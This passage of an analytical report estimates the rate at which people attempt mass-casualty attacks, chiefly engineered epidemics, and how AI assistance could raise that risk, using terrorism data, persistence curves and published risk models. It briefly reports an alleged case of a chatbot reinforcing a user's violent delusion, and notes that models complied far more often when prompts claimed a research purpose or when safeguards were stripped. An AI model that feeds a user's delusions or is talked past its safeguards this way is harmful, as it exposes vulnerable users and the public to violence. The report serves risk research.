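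Small changes to the steps account for much of such a gap. With an 80 percent chance of passing each of twenty obstacles, one attempt in 87 would succeed. Righetti warned his reviewers about what he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people who multiply the chances of many steps often forget that a group able to pass the early ones is probably more skilled or determined than average, and therefore more likely to pass the rest. The decade after 2006 could not settle the dispute, because Bunn's own model gave a 71 percent chance that no attack would happen.

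Forecasts of attempts would be much easier to test than forecasts of catastrophes. Righetti's rate of 0.03 implies six attempts by science graduates in ten years, while his appendix implies 0.2 attempts. If a security service could detect every such attempt and found none in a decade, it could reject the higher rate, because the chance of seeing no attempts at that rate is only 0.25 percent. No public database is nearly that complete, but Righetti thinks government agencies with private records may be able to narrow the estimate.

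## Whether willingness stays the same over time and as AI makes harm easier

The rates so far describe the past, and they apply to the future only if people stay about as willing to cause mass harm as they were, which is doubtful. Political violence rises and falls for reasons that have little to do with technology, and making mass harm easier with AI may attract people who would not have tried it before.

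### Waves and copying

Gary LaFree's *Recent Trends and Future Concerns in Worldwide Terrorism* reports that attacks in the Global Terrorism Database rose from 1,333 in 2002 to 16,903 in 2014, then fell by half by 2019. Between 2002 and 2014, the rate rose from about 0.2 attacks per million people to 2.3. Hadshar's 2010 to 2019 average of 1.44 per million would have overestimated the 2002 rate about sevenfold. START's changes to its collection methods in 2008 and 2012 probably account for part of the recorded rise, but the method did not change during the fall after 2014.

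Attacks can fall even when just as many people are willing to carry them out. LaFree suggests that attacks in Afghanistan fell in some years partly because the Taliban had retaken so much of the country.

Jihadist attacks in the West followed a similar course, increasing from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, according to Righetti. *Rise O Muwahhid, Wherever You May Be* (2020), published by ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counts 116 attacks between 2004 and 2019. This averages about seven a year, which is higher than the rate in the quiet years and less than half the rate in the busy ones.

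Such swings are much larger than chance would produce at a steady rate. If attacks had occurred independently at an average of 5 a year, the chance of 15 or more in a given year would have been about 0.02 percent. The confidence intervals in earlier sections assume a steady rate, so they are too narrow as forecasts.

*Jihadist Attacks in the West* (Vidino and Marone, 2022) attributes the swings mainly to events abroad, above all Islamic State's declaration of a caliphate in June 2014. It counts 50 attacks and 397 deaths in the three years after the declaration, then 68 attacks and 90 deaths in the following five. The rate of attacks fell only slightly, from 1.4 to 1.1 a month, but deaths per attack fell from almost eight to just over one. Arrests for jihadist offences in the European Union fell from 718 in 2016 to 254 in 2020. These measures fell by very different amounts, and partly because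 policing improved, so none of them measures willingness alone.

Waves add little to the uncertainty about epidemic attempts, because that uncertainty is already so large. If the rate of 0.003 attempts per million graduates a year could be wrong by a factor of ten, and a wave could independently shift it by a factor of three, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 13. It is also unclear whether people who want mass death follow the same waves as jihadists. The organizations that drove the worldwide rise after 2002 were mostly insurgents fighting for territory.

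Copycat attempts could matter more. Righetti cites studies suggesting that media coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to more of them, and suggests that heavy coverage of a dangerous new virus might prompt several attempts at once. If each attempt inspires *n* others on average, one spontaneous attempt leads to an average of 1/(1 − *n*) attempts, including the first. If *n* is two thirds, that average is three.

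A decade without an attempt is weaker evidence of a low rate if attempts come in clusters than if they are independent. For example, a rate of 0.003 per million per year implies 0.6 attempts per decade among 20 million graduates. The chance of at least one attempt in a decade is then 45 percent if attempts are independent, but only 18 percent if they come in clusters of three. There has also been no successful attack with a contagious agent for anyone to imitate. A deliberate epidemic might inspire lone attackers, even though COVID-19 apparently did not inspire al-Qaeda or Islamic State.

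### Trends in 2025 and 2026

Terrorism is declining worldwide but not in the West. Deaths in 2025 were about half the 2015 peak of 10,882, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026). In the West, attacks rose from 32 in 2023 to 52 in 2024, according to the institute's website, Vision of Humanity. Seven of the 19 countries where the impact of terrorism grew in 2025 were Western (Institute for Economics & Peace, 2026).

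Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) has the most detailed recent figures, which include attacks that failed or that police foiled. The table combines these figures with the 2024 breakdown reported by Gript, an Irish news site.

| European Union | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 58 | 45 |
| Jihadist | 24 | 24 |
| Left-wing and anarchist | 21 | 12 |
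| Right-wing | 1 | 5 |
| Separatist | 4 | 0 |
| Other or unspecified | 8 | 4 |
| Deaths | 5 | 6 |
| Arrests for terrorist offences | 449 | 486 |

The total number of attacks fell by 22 percent, mostly because there were fewer left-wing attacks, which mainly damaged buildings and vehicles. Jihadist attacks, which caused most of the deaths, stayed at 24 after rising from 14 in 2023. These figures are therefore weak evidence that willingness to kill declined, and looking only at the total would be misleading.

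The attacks also do not show growing interest in mass death. Of the 45 attacks, 15 were stabbings and 11 were bombings. Lone attackers carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, nine of them with a blade.

The people involved are getting younger. Europol reports that 130 of those arrested in 2025 were 18 or under, and the Institute for Economics & Peace finds that terrorism investigations involving young people have tripled since 2021. The institute also reports that radicalization took 18 months on average in 2005 and 13 months in 2016, and can now happen within weeks. The last figure isn't an average, so the three don't establish how much faster radicalization has become.

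AI could change willingness directly by helping to radicalize people. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that this may be AI's most important social effect, because a chatbot can validate a lonely person's grievances for months. It also warns that most isolated people never become terrorists. The evidence so far is mostly individual cases. Dexter Ingram, a former US counterterrorism official, describes a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini chatbot built up a delusion that led a man to wait, armed, near Miami's airport for a truck that did not exist. Google says that Gemini repeatedly identified itself as AI and referred him to a crisis line, and no court has ruled on the case.

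### How long people keep trying

AI may have a larger effect on how much patience an attack requires. Righetti estimates how many would-be attackers would keep working on a biological weapon as the months pass. He starts with people who would work for at least one month, his minimum for willingness, and assumes that half of them drop out with each doubling of time:

S(t) = t^−k

Here *S(t)* is the share still working after *t* months, and *k* is about 1, with a 90 percent range from 0.5 to 1.55. The table compares his rounded estimates with two sets of past plots that Hadshar examined.

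| Months of effort | Righetti's estimate | 90% range | 13 plots with unconventional weapons | 14 plots by lone attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 20–60% | at least 46% | at least 67% |
| 6 | 16% | 7–40% | at least 38% | at least 33% |
| 12 | 8% | 2–30% | at least 23% | at least 7% |
| 24 | 4% | 1–20% | at least 8% | at least 7% |

Righetti's main text mistakenly gives 32 percent as the chance that someone willing to work for six weeks would go on to three months. On this curve, that chance is about half, and 32 percent is the chance for someone willing to work for one month.

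The past plots could understate or overstate how long plotters would persist. Police ended many of them, and those plotters might have continued for longer. But someone who gives up after five weeks seldom appears in a database, so known plotters are probably more patient than average. People who choose biology might also be more committed than people who choose a gun.

Righetti also uses a survey of specialists and superforecasters, but he reports its results inconsistently. The main text gives medians of about 35, 15 and 5 percent for three, six and twelve months, while the appendix gives 50, 20 and 8 percent for the specialists. As a rough check, he looks at ordinary commitments such as diets in clinical trials, where 44 percent of participants remained after six months. Drop-out rates are reassuringly similar across such different activities, but dieters do not face the risk of prison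 that attackers do.

If AI cut a twelve-month task to three months, the share of would-be attackers who stayed with it would quadruple, from 8 to 32 percent. On this curve the increase depends only on the ratio of the two times, so cutting two years to six months would also quadruple the share. The share grows by a factor of 4^*k*, which ranges from 2 to 8.6 over Righetti's range for *k*. The plots with unconventional weapons imply a twofold increase. The plots by lone attackers imply a more than ninefold increase, but only about one of those 14 plots lasted a year.

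If 20 million graduates start attempts at a rate of 0.003 per million graduates a year, there is one attempt about every 17 years. An attempt by someone who would persist for twelve months then happens about once in 200 years, and one by someone who would persist for three months about once in 50.

The curve describes how long people continue once they begin, so it doesn't show whether more people would begin. More may do so if the work looks shorter and more likely to succeed. Righetti allows for something like this in his AI scenario by doubling the rate for people without doctorates. His definition leaves out anyone who would give up within a month. If the same curve held for shorter periods, four times as many people would work for a week as for a month. Nobody has data to test this, but a rate based on a month's effort would be too low for an attack that took only days to prepare.

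### Counting perseverance twice

The fourfold increase is easy to count twice, because some estimates of technical success already allow for people giving up. Righetti's estimate that 1 percent of science graduates could make a virus is one of them. In the survey, the median chance of success was 0.8 percent after three months of work, 3.5 percent after six and 7 percent after twelve. On Righetti's curve, 16 percent of those who start would stop between three and six months, 8 percent between six and twelve months, and 8 percent would last a year or more. If we ignore anyone who stops before three months, the overall success rate is

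16% × 0.8% + 8% × 3.5% + 8% × 7% ≈ 1%

More than half of the expected successes come from the few who last a year.

Now suppose that one month with AI achieves as much as four months without it. The 32 percent who last three months would have the 7 percent chance that used to take a year. Another 32 percent would stop between six weeks and three months, with a 3.5 percent chance, and the remaining 36 percent would have a 0.8 percent chance:

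32% × 7% + 32% × 3.5% + 36% × 0.8% ≈ 3.7%

The success rate nearly quadruples, and that increase already includes the effect of needing less patience. A forecaster who multiplied by four again for patience would get about 15 percent, which is four times too high.

The curve does belong in the calculation when a success rate excludes people who quit. For example, a laboratory trial might report a success rate only for novices who completed eight weeks. Someone using that rate would need to multiply it by the share of would-be attackers willing to work for eight weeks.

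### Skill and malice

Forecasters also need to know whether skilled people are more or less willing to attack than others, because this determines how much AI could add to the danger. The next table shows what happens if AI gives everyone the skill in a hypothetical population of 100 million, where 100 people are willing to attack and one person in a thousand already has the skill.

| Willing people compared with everyone else | Willing and skilled today | Willing and skilled with AI | Increase |
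|---|---|---|---|
| Five times as likely to be skilled | 0.5 | 100 | 200-fold |
| Equally likely | 0.1 | 100 | 1,000-fold |
| One fifth as likely | 0.02 | 100 | 5,000-fold |

If skilled people are unusually peaceful, the present danger is low, but AI would increase it more because the novices it enables would be more willing to cause harm than today's experts.

The best-known evidence that technical education and extremism can go together comes from the sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog, who found that engineers are strongly over-represented among violent Islamists from Muslim countries, even compared with other graduates. They pointed to frustrated ambitions and a way of thinking that some engineers share with extremists, and doubted that recruitment for technical skills alone explained the pattern. The finding is good evidence that technical training doesn't make people harmless,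 but much weaker evidence about biologists, or about people who want to kill everyone rather than fight for a cause.

Engineers can be over-represented in terrorist groups and still be a small minority. CSIS observes that members are not usually elite scientists or engineers. A shortage of experts can limit even a large organization. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* describes how Islamic State's vehicle bombs became less deadly towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died.

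Insiders such as Bruce Ivins show that a successful career does not rule out violence. Some people may acquire a skill in order to attack, as prosecutors allege of the flydubai co-pilot. Amodei argues, however, that qualified people have too much to lose. The ages of recent suspects give his argument some support, at least for the current wave in Europe, where more than a quarter of the people arrested in 2025 were too young to have finished a science degree. If recruits to mass violence increasingly resemble these young suspects, the third row of the table is the most realistic, and past attacks by skilled people are a poor guide to what unskilled people would do with more ability.

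### Attackers choose their weapons

The formula for expected attempts treats willingness as a fixed rate, like the failure rate of a machine part. In 2011 the risk analysts Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox argued that this can mislead terrorism analysts, because attackers decide what to do based on what they know about their chances and the defences.

Suppose ten attackers can choose between a weapon that succeeds 20 percent of the time and one that succeeds 10 percent of the time. All ten choose the first, and on average two succeed. A new defence then cuts the first weapon's success rate to 5 percent. An analyst who assumes the attackers will keep using the first weapon predicts an average of 0.5 successes, but if they all switch to the second, the average will be one. The defence still helps, but only two thirds as much as the analyst expected.

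If AI made biological attacks easier, some people who would now use a gun might choose a disease instead. The rate of public mass shootings gives a rough upper limit on this effect. In the United States, they occur at 0.015 per million adults a year, five times the rate of 0.003 for epidemic attempts. If every such killer switched, and nobody else became willing, the rate of epidemic attempts would rise to 0.018, six times the current rate. Most of them probably would not switch, but the limit leaves out would-be killers who are not drawn to shootings, and there may be many of them in countries with few guns.

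Whether attackers would switch to more complex weapons depends on why they use simple ones now. CSIS describes terrorist groups as technologically conservative. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of attacks in the last decade because they are cheap and reliable. A failed experiment wastes scarce money and can expose a whole network to the police. ICCT finds that jihadists in the West have moved towards knives, axes and cars, which are even simpler. Broekaert and Clarke report that when Islamic State supporters began using generative AI in 2023, they used it mainly for propaganda.

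However, much of this conservatism is a response to difficulty, so it might not last if the difficulty went away. Broekaert and Clarke cite the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists adopt technologies that are cheap, easy to get and simple to use. They also describe how adoption begins with clumsy experiments and improves with practice until governments learn to respond. Islamic State built its own armed drones without government help, although it had not invented the technology. A group that avoids biology because it is expensive and unreliable could change its mind if it became cheaper and more reliable.

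Established groups will probably be slow to take up biological weapons because they are conservative in their methods and need to protect their supporters. These reasons don't apply much to individuals who want to kill without limit, since they have no supporters to protect and would find a knife or a car a poor substitute. A forecaster could reasonably hold the rate for political groups steady while letting the rate for such individuals rise as biological attacks get easier.

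Defenders also adapt. CSIS notes that the British learned to disarm bombs remotely in response to the Provisional IRA, and expects AI to help police analyse suspicious purchases and travel. Vidino and Marone found that European police had become much better at stopping complex plots, which involve more people and more communication. A long biological project by one person would give police fewer messages to intercept but more time to detect it, though they would have less time if AI shortened the project.

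### Records of AI misuse

AI companies can see some people's plans before anyone acts, so their records might measure willingness more directly than a history of attacks. So far, the companies have published little that researchers could use to calculate a rate. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 misuse reports mostly described selected cases of hacking, fraud and propaganda. To estimate willingness, a researcher would need to know how many different people had sought help with mass violence, out of how many users, over what period.

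Most public information comes from outside the AI companies. Ingram reports that Tech Against Terrorism, which studies extremists' use of technology, has logged more than 30 public cases in which AI helped with terrorism or mass violence, with more than 70 deaths. He also describes a 2026 study in which Antonia Juelich, a researcher on a Cambridge programme, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival group. They told her that fighters had used chatbots for bomb design and logistics, and one commander described workshops with foreign instructors. These sources show that violent people use AI, but neither gives the total number of users needed to calculate a rate. Most of the people involved would probably have been violent anyway.

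Counts of harmful requests to AI models would be misleading unless they excluded testing. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with about 2,500 prompts based on real cases. If every model received every prompt, this project alone produced about 67,500 requests that looked malicious but were only tests.

Curiosity is a bigger problem. Suppose a service has 100 million users, and 0.003 per million of them, or 0.3 people, seriously pursue an epidemic in a given year. Suppose also that one user in 100,000, or 1,000 people, asks an alarming question out of curiosity. If reviewers wrongly judged just 1 percent of these curious users malicious, they would flag ten innocent people, more than 30 for every real attacker. Sageman's hypothetical test for terrorists fails for the same reason.

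Users' own explanations are of limited help. In the same tests, models complied with 42 percent of requests when the prompt described the purpose as research, up from 17 percent. Attackers therefore have a reason to claim to be researchers, but some people who make that claim are telling the truth.

Behaviour over time should be more informative. A curious person may ask one shocking question and move on, and a professional tester can often confirm an employer or a contract. Someone who returns to the same project for weeks, hides its purpose, asks about buying materials and expresses a wish to kill is much more worrying. Weeks of work would also come close to Righetti's definition of willingness. Europol reports that in Belgium in September 2025, internet searches about making explosives led to the detection of two young men who wanted to attack a public figure. But we would also need to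 know how many people made similar searches without planning an attack.

Such records could provide an upper limit even if the sorting is imperfect. If a company investigated every alarming account among 100 million users and could not rule out malice in five cases in a year, the rate among its users would probably be below 0.12 per million per year. Lowering the limit to 0.003 would take about 1.2 billion user-years with no cases, which only the largest services could supply.

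The limit would hold only for people who use the service openly. Juelich's commander said the laptops at the workshops came with software to hide users' locations and encrypt their messages. Anyone can also download an open model, remove its safeguards and run it offline, where no company can see the requests. In Tech Against Terrorism's tests, two models altered in this way complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. A ban may push a determined person towards such a model, or towards a new account that the company counts as a second person.

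Companies could still learn a good deal from changes over time, even without knowing the true rate of willingness. If they kept the same definitions and reviewed a random sample of flagged accounts each year, a rise in the share with apparent intent would suggest that willingness was growing. They would have to allow for changes in who uses the service, and for new models that attract more attempts because they are more capable.

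## From a willingness rate to the risk of catastrophic AI misuse

Forecasters usually estimate risk by extending the basic formula for attempts to include the chance of success and the harm that follows. Published models differ in how many of these factors they treat separately.

### A model with two numbers

John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, suggests in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018) that civilizations may destroy themselves soon after many of their members gain the means to do so. This could explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations. Sotos calls the number of people who can end civilization *E* and the chance that each does so in a given year *P*.

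Each person refrains for a year with probability 1 − *P*. If people act independently, the chance that all of them refrain for *y* years is

C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

Setting this to one half and solving for *y* gives the median survival time:

y = ln 0.5 / (E ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.7/(EP)

To estimate *E*, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.56 million authors, about 180,000 of whom had written at least five of the papers. He used the second figure to approximate the number of people who could exploit some future technique capable of ending civilization.

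If *P* is one in ten million, *EP* is 0.018, the median survival time is 39 years, and the chance of surviving a century is 17 percent. If *P* is instead 0.003 per million, the rate that best fitted the corrected evidence on science graduates, the median is about 1,300 years and the chance of surviving a century is 95 percent. The choice of *E* matters as much. With *P* at one in ten million, counting all 1.56 million authors would cut the median survival time from 39 years to between four and five.

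However, *P* differs from a willingness rate because it includes accidents and foolishness, and because Sotos assumes that every attempt succeeds. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the 39 years would become 3,900. Using a willingness rate as *P* therefore exaggerates the danger, probably by a lot.

He also writes that his formula gives the best case for any average value of *P*, which is true if people differ from one another and the average is known. One person who acquires the skill in order to use it, with a *P* of 1, ends civilization within a year however peaceful everyone else is. But uncertainty about the average makes the chance of survival higher than the formula gives. If *EP* is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1, the chance of surviving fifty years is 48 percent, not the 8 percent calculated from the average *EP*.

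An earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos generalizes, shows how much estimates of humanity's survival time depend on how the end is defined. It assumes that each of ten billion people has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills half the population, which implies about 1,000 attacks in the first year. Yet Cooper found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average before falling below 4,000 people, presumably because potential attackers die along with everyone else. At about 300,000 survivors, attacks become rare enough for population growth of 2 percent a year to make up the losses.

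### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Sotos assumes everyone has the same abilities. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether the greater biological danger comes from the many actors with few resources or the few with great power. They model an attack as a chain of independent steps. An actor's chance of completing each step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve, and power follows a power law, so very powerful actors are rare.

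According to *Who Should We Fear More*, a biological attack is most likely to come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps needed for an attack falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a million weak actors each have a 10 percent chance of completing any given step, and a hundred strong actors each have a 90 percent chance. If everyone tried an attack with six steps, about one weak actor and 53 strong ones would succeed. With four steps, about 100 weak actors and 66 strong ones would succeed. Removing a step multiplies the number of successful weak actors by ten, but the number of successful strong actors by only 1.1.

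A difference in willingness can shift this balance as much as adding or removing a step. If weak actors were ten times less willing than strong ones, they would succeed at the four-step attack ten times for every 66 successes by strong actors, and they would have more successes than strong actors only at three steps. An AI system that removes steps therefore makes the willingness of ordinary people more important, and theirs is the hardest to infer from past attacks.

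If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one does most to limit who succeeds. Montague (2023) notes that a single step much harder than the rest could overturn the conclusion about which actors pose the greatest threat. In his summary of that conclusion, weak actors pose most of the danger, but this matches the published abstract only when the chain of steps is short.

Other models do not treat willingness as a separate factor. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* includes a deliberately naive calculation that extends the power law for past chemical and biological attacks to an attack that kills five billion people. If there is one attack a year and such a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of leading to extinction, the annual risk of extinction is about 1.4 in a million. This approach assumes that the current mix of willingness and ability stays fixed, so it cannot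 show how the risk would change if AI changed only ability.

### Six factors

Righetti separates the factors that AI might change from those it probably would not. He considers only individuals and groups of up to five people, which leaves out the most powerful actors in Sandberg and Nelson's model. His formula is

expected deaths per year = actors × laboratory success × operational success × radicalization rate × escalation × deaths per epidemic

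Laboratory success is the share of people who could make a virus under good conditions. Operational success is the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police. Escalation is the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people.

The table gives his central values, and arrows mark the ones that change in his main AI scenario. The rows for people able to act and for attempts are calculated from the other rows.

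| | Biologists with a laboratory doctorate | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People able to act | 19,500 → 39,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 26,000 → 520,000 |
| Willing, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
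| Attempts per year by people able to act | 0.0059 → 0.0117 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0003 → 0.0104 |

Today's figures add up to 97,500 people able to act, close to the 89,000 that Righetti gets by simulation. His summary table labels the operational figures as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped", but they must be success rates, because taking the label literally would give well over 200,000 people.

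The 97,500 would make 0.0077 attempts a year, or one every 130 years. Righetti puts escalation at 20 percent, rounding up the product of three guesses (40, 50 and 80 percent), which is 16 percent. The yearly chance of an epidemic is then 0.0077 × 20%, or 0.15 percent, the same as his published figure. Biologists account for about three quarters of it. (The share is closer to two thirds if one uses the group totals he reports from his simulations.)

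He assumes that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Multiplying 2.5 million by 0.15 percent gives about 3,800 deaths a year, nearly twice his published 2,000. The published figure is lower because it is the median of his simulations, and the mean is higher. His 90 percent interval runs from 146 to 35,000 deaths, and if the results are roughly log-normal, the mean is about 8,000.

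### The AI scenario

In the main scenario's trial, AI raises the share of graduates who can make a virus in a laboratory within three months by ten percentage points. A separate panel judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. Righetti estimates the risk before any new safeguards.

The number of people able to act rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.05 percent. The central values in the table give slightly higher results of 1.13 million people and 1.1 percent. The chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold while the number of people able to act rises elevenfold, because most of the added people belong to groups that he considers less willing than biologists.

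Righetti assumes the rate of operational success stays the same, so this result includes no added risk from better attack plans. Righetti's reasoning is that the help from AI would roughly cancel out the lower ability of the people it brings in.

He explains in a footnote that he doubled willingness among people without a biology doctorate. Without the doubling, the yearly chance would rise to 0.68 percent instead of 1.1 percent, so nearly half of the increase in risk comes from a guess about motivation, which no laboratory trial could confirm. It is reasonable to assume an increase, but there is no evidence that the factor should be two rather than 1.2 or five.

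A second scenario adds AI help in identifying more dangerous viruses. It raises the yearly chance to 1.3 percent and expected deaths from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. Willingness and the number of capable people stay the same, and most of the extra deaths come from a higher death toll per epidemic.

### Changing the willingness rate

The next table recomputes the yearly chance of an epidemic with different rates. The first change lowers the rate by a factor of thirty, which is how much the rates for graduates differ between Righetti's main text and his appendix.

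| Willingness | Today | AI scenario | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| As adopted | 0.15% | 1.1% | 7-fold |
| Thirty times lower for everyone | 0.005% | 0.04% | 7-fold |
| Ten times higher for everyone | 1.5% | 11% | 7-fold |
| Thirty times lower for biologists only | 0.04% | 0.9% | 22-fold |
| Thirty times lower for everyone except biologists | 0.12% | 0.26% | 2-fold |
| 0.003 per million for everyone today, doubled by AI except for biologists | 0.006% | 0.13% | 23-fold |

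The yearly chance with AI could be from 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 9. The sevenfold increase is also uncertain, because it depends on how willing biologists are compared with other people. It stays the same if everyone's willingness changes by the same factor. But if biologists are no more willing than others, today's risk is very low and AI multiplies it by more than twenty.

In the last row, the risk with AI is slightly lower than Righetti's estimate of the current risk. Someone who accepts the corrected rate for graduates, and sees no reason to treat biologists differently, should therefore be no more worried about Righetti's AI scenario than Righetti is about the present.

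Righetti also varied two factors for graduates alone. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when only their laboratory success rate rose to 10 percent, and below 33,000 when only their willingness rose to one per million. Raising both pushed expected deaths above 100,000. Forecasters who vary ability or willingness while holding the other fixed could therefore miss most of the danger.

If his intervals are log-normal, willingness accounts for about half the variance in the graduates' contribution to the risk and about 60 percent of the variance in the biologists'. The 90 percent range for the graduates' contribution is about 700-fold. Knowing their laboratory success exactly would narrow it to about 200-fold, and knowing their willingness exactly, to 100-fold. Trials of AI assistance are worthwhile, but even a perfect one would leave most of the uncertainty.

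### Other estimates of the overall risk

Several groups have directly estimated the yearly chance of an epidemic. The survey figures for the AI scenario come from the question Righetti considers closest to his own.

| | Today | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| His eleven reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The six specialists among them | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute survey | 0.3% | about 2% |

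Unlike Righetti's estimate, the survey included accidents and attacks by any kind of actor, but only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. Righetti suggests that accidents explain why the survey's figure for today is twice his. That is plausible, though the higher death threshold should lower the survey's figure.

The reviewers expected a smaller effect from AI than he did. The median specialist thought the number of people able to make a virus would rise from 75,000 to 350,000, less than fivefold. At least three reviewers considered or commented on raising the willingness rates in the AI scenario, and one decided against it because the change seemed too speculative. Another expected willingness to rise in every group, most of all among graduates.

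Forecasters can reach similar totals while disagreeing about willingness. Someone whose estimate of willingness is a tenth of Righetti's, and whose estimate of the success rate is ten times higher, would arrive at the same yearly chance of catastrophe. But the two would disagree about how much AI could raise that chance, since a success rate that is already high has less room to rise.

### Actors and attempts in cybercrime models

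SaferAI, a research organization that measures AI risk, uses a similar structure for computer crime. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) multiplies the number of actors by the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. For example, if 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 20 percent, the expected damage rises to about $207 million a year.

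The number of actors in these models includes only people who would attempt an attack, so it already combines ability and willingness. This shortcut is sensible for cybercrime, where investigators see many attacks every year, but it wouldn't work for epidemics, where there may be no active attackers to count.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of attack. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk. No single factor explained most of the increase across the nine.

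For one of the models, nine security experts gave estimates, discussed their differences and then estimated again. They disagreed much more about AI's effect on the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage than about its effect on the chance of success. This is partly because a probability, unlike a count, cannot exceed 100 percent. But the result also suggests that willingness is hard to forecast even in a field with plenty of data.

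The researchers also asked language models to role-play experts. These simulated experts usually predicted smaller increases in the counts than the human experts did, and gave narrower ranges. A narrow range from a language model is poor evidence that the true number is known precisely. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

Unlike most AI risks, the risk of a biological attack can be checked against past events. Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is loose. At 0.15 percent a year, the chance of no epidemic from such an attack in the 54 years to 2024 would be 92 percent. At ten times that rate it would still be 44 percent, and fewer people were capable of such an attack in the past. The future will not provide a quick test either. If the AI scenario came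 true tomorrow and Righetti's estimate of 1.05 percent a year were right, there would be a 90 percent chance of no such epidemic in the following decade.

### What trials and developers measure

Recent evidence on how much AI increases people's capabilities is mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes that AI helps much more with digital tasks than with physical ones. In a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But in the 153-person laboratory trial, AI gave novices no significant advantage on the main tasks.

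If that trial's two groups were about equal in size, the 95 percent interval for the effect of AI runs from roughly nine percentage points lower to six points higher, which excludes the ten-point gain that Righetti uses as a threshold. But the trial's tasks and participants differed from those in Righetti's scenario, and it used models from mid-2025. Today's models are much more capable, so the result should not be treated as current. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis arguing that such studies exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill.

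With 100 participants, the trial in Righetti's scenario would be too small to give a clear answer. If half of them used AI and the true success rates were 11 percent with AI and 1 percent without it, five or six people in the AI group would succeed, and probably one or none in the other group. A difference of five successes to one could easily be due to chance.

Developers' safety policies rely on this kind of evidence. Murray and colleagues describe these policies as setting capability thresholds, each with safeguards that the developer must apply once a model reaches it. They object that such policies do not measure risk and often miss how attackers behave. Such a policy does not need to state an assumption about willingness, and their description includes none.

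That omission is defensible for a company deciding when to add safeguards, because capability is easier to test. But a developer that keeps a capability from the public is still implicitly assuming that enough people would misuse it to justify the restriction. If the developer published a range for that number, outsiders could challenge it.

Murray and colleagues would prefer limits on risk itself, as in aviation, where American regulators require certain catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Whether AI met a similar limit for epidemics would depend directly on willingness. If the limit allowed AI to add at most half a percentage point to the yearly chance of an epidemic, the added risk in the main scenario would exceed it at Righetti's willingness rates and fall well below it at rates thirty times lower.

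### The $100 billion threshold

Righetti compares his AI scenario with the definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. At $8.75 million per death, a figure that US government agencies use in cost-benefit analysis, the loss is $105 billion a year, just over the $100 billion that he takes as the threshold. If willingness were 5 percent lower, the loss would fall below that threshold.

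The comparison has other problems. The wording Righetti quotes from OpenAI is "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage", which is more than $100 billion. Economic damage also probably doesn't include a dollar value for lives. Righetti separately estimates economic losses at $0.57 million per death, which would make the added loss about $7 billion a year.

More importantly, OpenAI's definition seems to describe the size of a disaster, whereas Righetti's figure is an average that includes many years in which nothing happens. The definition also covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people. Any event that Righetti counts as an epidemic kills at least 10,000, so it would be severe harm however unlikely it was. On that reading, willingness affects how probable severe harm is but not whether the definition applies.

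Expected losses are still useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention. The table scales Righetti's 12,000 deaths to other rates.

| Willingness | Added deaths per year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty times lower | 400 | $3.5 billion |
| 0.003 per million for everyone today | 1,600 | $14 billion |
| As adopted | 12,000 | $105 billion |
| Ten times higher | 120,000 | $1.05 trillion |

A safeguard that prevents half of the added risk is worth having at all four rates if it costs $1 billion a year, but only at the two higher rates if it costs $20 billion. Withholding a useful model altogether, at $200 billion a year, would be worthwhile only at the highest rate. These costs are invented, but cheap safeguards on the most dangerous biological help are easy to justify despite the uncertainty, while very expensive measures are not.

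The figures in the table are based on medians. If the simulated results are log-normal, using means would raise the figures about fourfold, and the $20 billion safeguard would then also be worthwhile at 0.003 per million.

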